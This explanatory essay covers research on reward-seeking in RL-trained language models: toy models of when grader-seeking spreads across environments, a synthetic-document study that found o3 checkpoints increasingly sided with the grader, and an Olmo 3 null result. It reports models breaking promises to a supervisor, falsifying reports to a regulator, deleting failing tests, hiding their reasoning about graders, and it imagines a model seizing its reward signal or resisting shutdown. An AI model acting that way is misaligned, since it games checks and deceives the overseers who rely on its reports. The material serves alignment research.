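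Mallen and Shlegeris use the word "motivation" very loosely, to mean anything that helps predict what a network will do. Wanting every opening bracket in a program to have a closing one would count. Their model therefore doesn't assume that a network contains a long-term goal, or any separate part that holds its motives.

Reward-seeking does well on the selection half of this account because it leads to high reward wherever the model is capable enough to work out what the grader wants, provided that training doesn't penalise the extra reasoning too heavily. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of simple motives that training would favour as strongly as possible, and finds nothing special about reward-seeking among them. For example, a model might instead want to be the version that its developers keep.

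Redwood Research also considers it far from certain that any member of this family will arise, because developers can make well-intentioned motives score nearly as well. One technique is *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that a certain kind of cheating is acceptable. A model that cheats in those episodes is following instructions, so rewarding it doesn't necessarily strengthen a motive that conflicts with them.

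Whether training produces reward-seeking also depends on how likely the model is to reason about graders in the first place. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motives the reward function evaluates. Training can't reinforce reasoning about graders if the model never produces it, but a model trained on thousands of articles about reinforcement learning will probably produce it occasionally.

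### A race in one environment

*Physics of RL* turns these ideas into a small mathematical model. Each attempt at a task either involves reward-seeking or doesn't. If $p$ is the chance that it does, the expected reward is

$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,l$$

where $s$ is the average reward of reward-seeking attempts and $l$ is the average reward of the others. The post calls $l$ the *local skill*, because it comes from rules of thumb that may not work elsewhere.

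Training changes all three quantities. The post writes each as a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1, of an underlying number. If $z$, $x$ and $y$ are the underlying numbers for $p$, $s$ and $l$, then following the gradient of $R$ gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \alpha_z\,p(1-p)(s-l), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_s\,p\,s(1-s), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_l\,(1-p)\,l(1-l)$$

The constants $\alpha$ are *learnabilities*, which set how quickly each quantity responds to training. Reward-seeking becomes more common as long as it earns more reward than the local skill. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, so the more common approach gets most of the practice. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score.

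Suppose a model seeks reward in 1% of attempts, earning 0.6, and uses a local skill in the other 99%, earning 0.4, with every learnability equal to 1. Reward-seeking earns more at first, but the local skill gets 99% of the practice and initially improves 99 times as fast. It therefore overtakes reward-seeking long before reward-seeking has become noticeably more common, and after that, training makes reward-seeking rarer.

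Even in a single environment, reward-seeking can prevail over the local skill if that skill is slow to learn and reward-seeking has a large enough early advantage. It can also start with no advantage but improve quickly enough to pull ahead. Explicitly thinking about the grader might speed up this improvement by leading the model to strategies it would not otherwise try.

Some of this matches findings in ordinary reinforcement learning. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives similar equations for the separate responses that make up one strategy. These equations resemble the replicator equations of evolutionary biology, in which types that do better than average become more common. *Select and Improve* (2026) finds that reinforcement learning both selects among strategies a language model acquired in pretraining and improves them, and that selection sometimes matters more.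 If that holds for reward-seeking, how often and how skillfully the model seeks reward at the start would matter more than how fast it can learn to do so.

### Adding environments

The race changes when a model trains in many environments, because what it learns in one can *transfer* to others. The model might become more likely to think about graders in general, or better at guessing what they want. In the simplest version of the toy model, all environments are alike and transfer between any two has strength $c$. Training in $N$ environments at once then multiplies the effective learnability by

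$$m = 1 + (N-1)\,c$$

If reward-seeking transfers at 0.5 and local skill at 0, ten environments speed up reward-seeking 5.5-fold and the local skill not at all.

In the earlier example, reward-seeking would initially improve as fast as the local skill if $m$ were 99, which takes 197 environments when transfer is 0.5. With that many environments, reward-seeking keeps its early advantage and takes over. Fewer might be enough. *Physics of RL* uses the term *critical diversity* for the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking takes over.

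Critical diversity is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start of training. While $p$ is small, the outcome depends on the product $m\,p$, so a model that starts out reward-seeking in 0.1% of attempts needs about ten times the speed-up, or roughly 2,000 environments by the same calculation. The post's simulations show the same pattern, as a nearly straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. On this view, if developers keep adding environments, making reward-seeking rare before training only delays the problem.

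The post also simulates up to 10,000 environments that vary in difficulty and similarity, with more transfer between similar ones. The result is much the same as long as reward-seeking has an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the local skills. Transfer can also weaken reward-seeking. If thinking about the grader mostly wastes effort, more environments will make the habit disappear sooner.

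This threshold resembles the one Raventós and colleagues measured in small transformers trained on regression. With enough different tasks, those models used a general solution instead of stored ones. *Physics of RL*, however, derives its threshold from assumptions about transfer that nobody had tested. It calls several of them unrealistic and proposes experiments to check them. Researchers could, for instance, give a language model a known advantage from reward-seeking in some environments, then measure whether reward-seeking spreads to other environments faster than the other things the model learns.

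### Objections to the toy model

A commenter pointed out that skills other than reward-seeking also transfer. Arithmetic, for example, works in many environments and involves no thought of reward. Another participant agreed and said that most of the abstract reasoning skills developers want are general in this way.

This objection is serious because, in the model, diversity favours reward-seeking only if reward-seeking transfers better than its competitor. If both transfer at 0.5, ten environments speed up both 5.5-fold and neither gains on the other. A learner that reads instructions carefully, plans its work and checks its answers may do so well everywhere that thinking about the grader adds almost nothing. Doing what the user wants also works across environments, as long as the graders reward it. So diversity alone may favour reward-seeking much less than a mixture of environments whose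 graders have different flaws that a reward-seeker could find and exploit.

The same commenter wanted the model to account for how much of a network's capacity each strategy uses. Learning a separate skill for each of a thousand environments takes a lot of capacity, which would favour one shared strategy even more strongly than the model predicts. But a network that can't program gains little from knowing that a grader will run unit tests. If reward-seeking always depends on local skill in this way, the network has to learn the local skills anyway, and reward-seeking takes up extra capacity.

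*Physics of RL* treats the two skills as independent but acknowledges that this is probably quite unrealistic. It suggests a better version in which reward-seeking attempts benefit from local skill but not the reverse. Reward-seeking would then be more likely to win, because local skill could no longer gain an advantage from more practice.

The model also assumes that all environments train the same AI at the same time, but real developers train on different objectives in sequence. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* describes three possible results: the AI may learn one general strategy, learn different policies for different conditions, or keep switching strategy as training changes. The result depends partly on whether the AI can tell the environments apart. *Select and Improve* finds that reinforcement learning can teach an AI to use different strategies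 for different problems. An AI might therefore seek reward where it can easily tell what the grader rewards and rely on local skill elsewhere.

### Measuring the pressures

On 3 December 2026, researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework called *Trait Selection Decomposition*. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues ask why some traits, such as reasoning about the grader, become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework describes quantitatively the training pressures that raise or lower how often a trait occurs, and the researchers checked it on several training pipelines and models.

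The behavioral selection model explains verbally why a motive might spread, and *Physics of RL* gives numerical examples for a few hypothetical cases. Trait Selection Decomposition is meant to provide measurements for testing such arguments. It could also show developers which pressure is making a misaligned trait more common, so they could change that part of training instead of training against the trait after it has spread.

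Measurements of this kind could help settle whether more varied training favours reward-seeking even when the total amount of training stays the same. *Physics of RL* leaves this open because adding an environment there also adds training. A small change to its simplest version suggests that more variety could have this effect. With a fixed total, each of $N$ environments gets only $1/N$ of the training, so both speeds must be divided by $N$. The table again assumes that reward-seeking transfers at 0.5 and local skill doesn't transfer.

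| Environments | Speed of reward-seeking | Speed of local skill | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.01 | 50.5 |

The model gets so little practice in each environment that its local skill almost stops improving, but it still learns reward-seeking at half speed. If the budget is small, training may end before reward-seeking becomes common. The objection about arithmetic applies here too, because the same calculation holds for any strategy that works across environments. Whether varied training produces reward-seekers or just good general problem-solvers therefore depends on which strategy transfers best.

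### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeker acts the same as a model that does what its developers want. In work published in July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader.

The researchers used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that present something false as fact. Telling the model in a prompt what the grader rewards works less well, because a capable model may recognise a test. Even in this research, some models recognised they were being tested, including one that chose what users wanted, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

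The invented facts concerned three harmless choices in Python code: two ways of building a list, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. In one fictional world, OpenAI's grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones; in another, these preferences are reversed. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on about 20 million tokens of documents for each world. The documents described what people and graders preferred but never showed a model acting on it, so the model had no example to imitate.

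Each world needs two opposing preferences because of a problem in early trials. The team trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that European law required one way of building lists. The model concluded that the leadership must support the law and switched to the required method. Similarly, a model that only wants to help users might assume that they like whatever the grader rewards. If the documents state that users want the opposite, a desire to help them no longer explains why the model does what the grader rewards.

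Suppose the model uses double quotes at rate $r_1$ in the world where the grader wants them and the other authority doesn't, and at rate $r_0$ in the mirror-image world. The measure of siding with the grader is the difference in log odds:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{r_1}{1-r_1} - \ln\frac{r_0}{1-r_0}$$

A positive value means behaviour follows the grader. The team compared the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership with one another and with a control. The control was a fictional European law on clear code, which the model has little reason to follow.

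To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right authority every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it did so for all but the version trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training had only partly overcome it.

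### Reward-seeking during o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints (copies saved at different stages) from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3 for capability, without safety training. For each checkpoint, the team fine-tuned 36 models to cover every pair of authorities, every feature and both directions. They then tested each model on 14 sets of programming tasks.

Over the run, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, the leadership and the law. For all three comparisons, the estimated probability that the average gap had grown rounded to 1.000. The gap changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks but smaller and less consistent on the other two.

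The comparisons without the grader make it unlikely that later models had become more responsive to authority in general. But a model with a constant preference for the grader, and little preference among the others, could show the same pattern if later checkpoints remembered the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation, along with longer reasoning and several others, and found that none adequately accounted for the change.

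They also tested a moral choice. In one fictional world, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, these are reversed. The model then worked on a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards task completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log odds |
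|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

When the model believed that the grader valued honesty, the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one. The growth in reward-seeking therefore improved the model's behaviour under one belief about the grader and worsened it under the other. A developer who tested the model only with a grader that rewarded honesty would have seen progress. In a second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports to a regulator, the gap in behaviour between the two beliefs was also much larger for the late checkpoint than for the early one.

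Both fictional worlds lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its original level, probably because the documents made honesty more noticeable in general. Comparing the two worlds is therefore more informative than looking at any single percentage.

Højmark and colleagues then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On short tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models used, which suggests the models had learned a broader tendency to satisfy graders. Yudelson and Ivanov, who trained the same two base models to cheat, thought theirs had mostly learned a set of tricks. The findings are compatible if the broader tendency covers programming but not much else.

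The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and it doesn't establish what caused the growth. The study supports a link between reward-seeking and the amount of reinforcement learning, but it doesn't test the toy model's prediction about the diversity of environments, because OpenAI didn't train a second o3 on fewer environments for comparison.

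### A null result with Olmo 3

In December 2026, the LessWrong user vigji published an attempt to repeat the study on Olmo 3. Few models are better suited to this, because Ai2's *Olmo 3* release in November 2025 made the whole development process public, including the training data. Olmo also has public checkpoints from before and after *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which uses automatic checks such as unit tests. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) reports that the effect did not appear.

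One possible explanation is that Olmo's training really didn't make it a reward-seeker. Ai2, a non-profit institute, probably used far less reinforcement learning than OpenAI, on fewer kinds of environment. A less capable model may also be worse at working out what a grader wants, and so get little reward from trying. In the toy model, either difference could leave Olmo below the critical diversity. But nobody has estimated the critical diversity for a real model, so almost any result could be consistent with the toy model.

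The method may also have missed a real effect. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and fine-tuning recipe many times before the measurements became reliable. They warned that on a new model, a null result could mean either no reward-seeking or a poor set-up. Models sometimes failed to use the invented facts in programming tasks even when they could recite them. Højmark and colleagues had also fine-tuned all of o3's weights, whereas vigji trained adapters, small sets of added weights.

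The choice of authorities also matters, because OpenAI's leadership has an obvious connection with o3 but none with a model from another developer. Højmark and colleagues made the same point about Kimi, which shifted towards the grader much less than gpt-oss-120b did, even after training that rewarded cheating.

Researchers could help decide between these explanations by training a copy of Olmo to please its grader, as the original study did with gpt-oss-120b. If the method detected reward-seeking in that copy, the null result would be good evidence that the original Olmo does not seek reward. That result would not undermine the finding about o3, since a habit that depends on scale and variety should appear in some training runs and not others.

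### Whether a reward-seeker is innerly misaligned

A model that wants reward for its own sake seems to be inner-aligned, since reward is the base objective. If it deletes failing tests because the grader rewards that, the problem is outer misalignment, because the score is at fault.

Matters are less simple outside training. The table compares three motives that produce the same behaviour under an accurate grader.

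| What the model wants | Accurate grader | Flawed grader | No grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers intend | Acts as intended | Acts as intended and may lose reward | Acts as intended |
| Reward for its own sake | Acts as intended | Exploits the flaw | Depends on what it takes reward to be |
| Reward as a means to another goal | Acts as intended | Exploits the flaw if that helps it | Pursues the other goal |

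A model that wants reward only as a means to another goal is innerly misaligned, and if it seeks reward to stop training from changing that goal, it is deceptively aligned. Højmark and colleagues' measure can't distinguish a model that wants reward as a means from one that wants it for its own sake, because both follow the grader while it has power over them.

A model that seeks reward for its own sake will behave differently depending on what it treats as reward. A commenter on *Physics of RL* imagined a health assistant whose reward is calculated from a user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant might seize control of its reward signal and set it as high as possible, force the user to exercise all day, or suggest the sensible routines its designers intended.

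If the base objective is the rule that turns health data into a score, the assistant that forces the user to exercise pursues it faithfully, with terrible results. The assistant that seizes its reward signal pursues a proxy, a high number in a certain place, which matched the rule only while the assistant couldn't change the number directly. The post's reply to the commenter was that a reward-seeker could also behave well, for instance by asking what a good grader would reward if there were one. That comes close to what Hubinger and colleagues call corrigible alignment, in which a system pursues whatever it understands the base objective to be.

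The usual way to correct a proxy goal is to train on situations where it fails, as when researchers moved the coin in a few levels of CoinRun. This works poorly on a reward-seeker, which adjusts to whatever each new grader rewards. Alignment training may only teach it where graders check for honesty. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier research, which some of them worked on, where alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

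A reader of *Physics of RL* proposed rewarding models for staying on task instead of reasoning about the grader. But penalizing what a model writes could also teach it to reason about the grader without writing it down, and evidence from the Claude models shows that such unwritten reasoning already occurs. More accurate graders would at least remove some of the cases where reward conflicts with the developers' intentions.

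The harm a reward-seeker could do also depends on how far into the future its goal extends. If it seeks only to pass the current task, it has little to gain from resisting shutdown afterwards, but a model that seeks as much reward as possible over the long term has a reason to protect itself and take control of the grader, much like a model with any other long-term goal.
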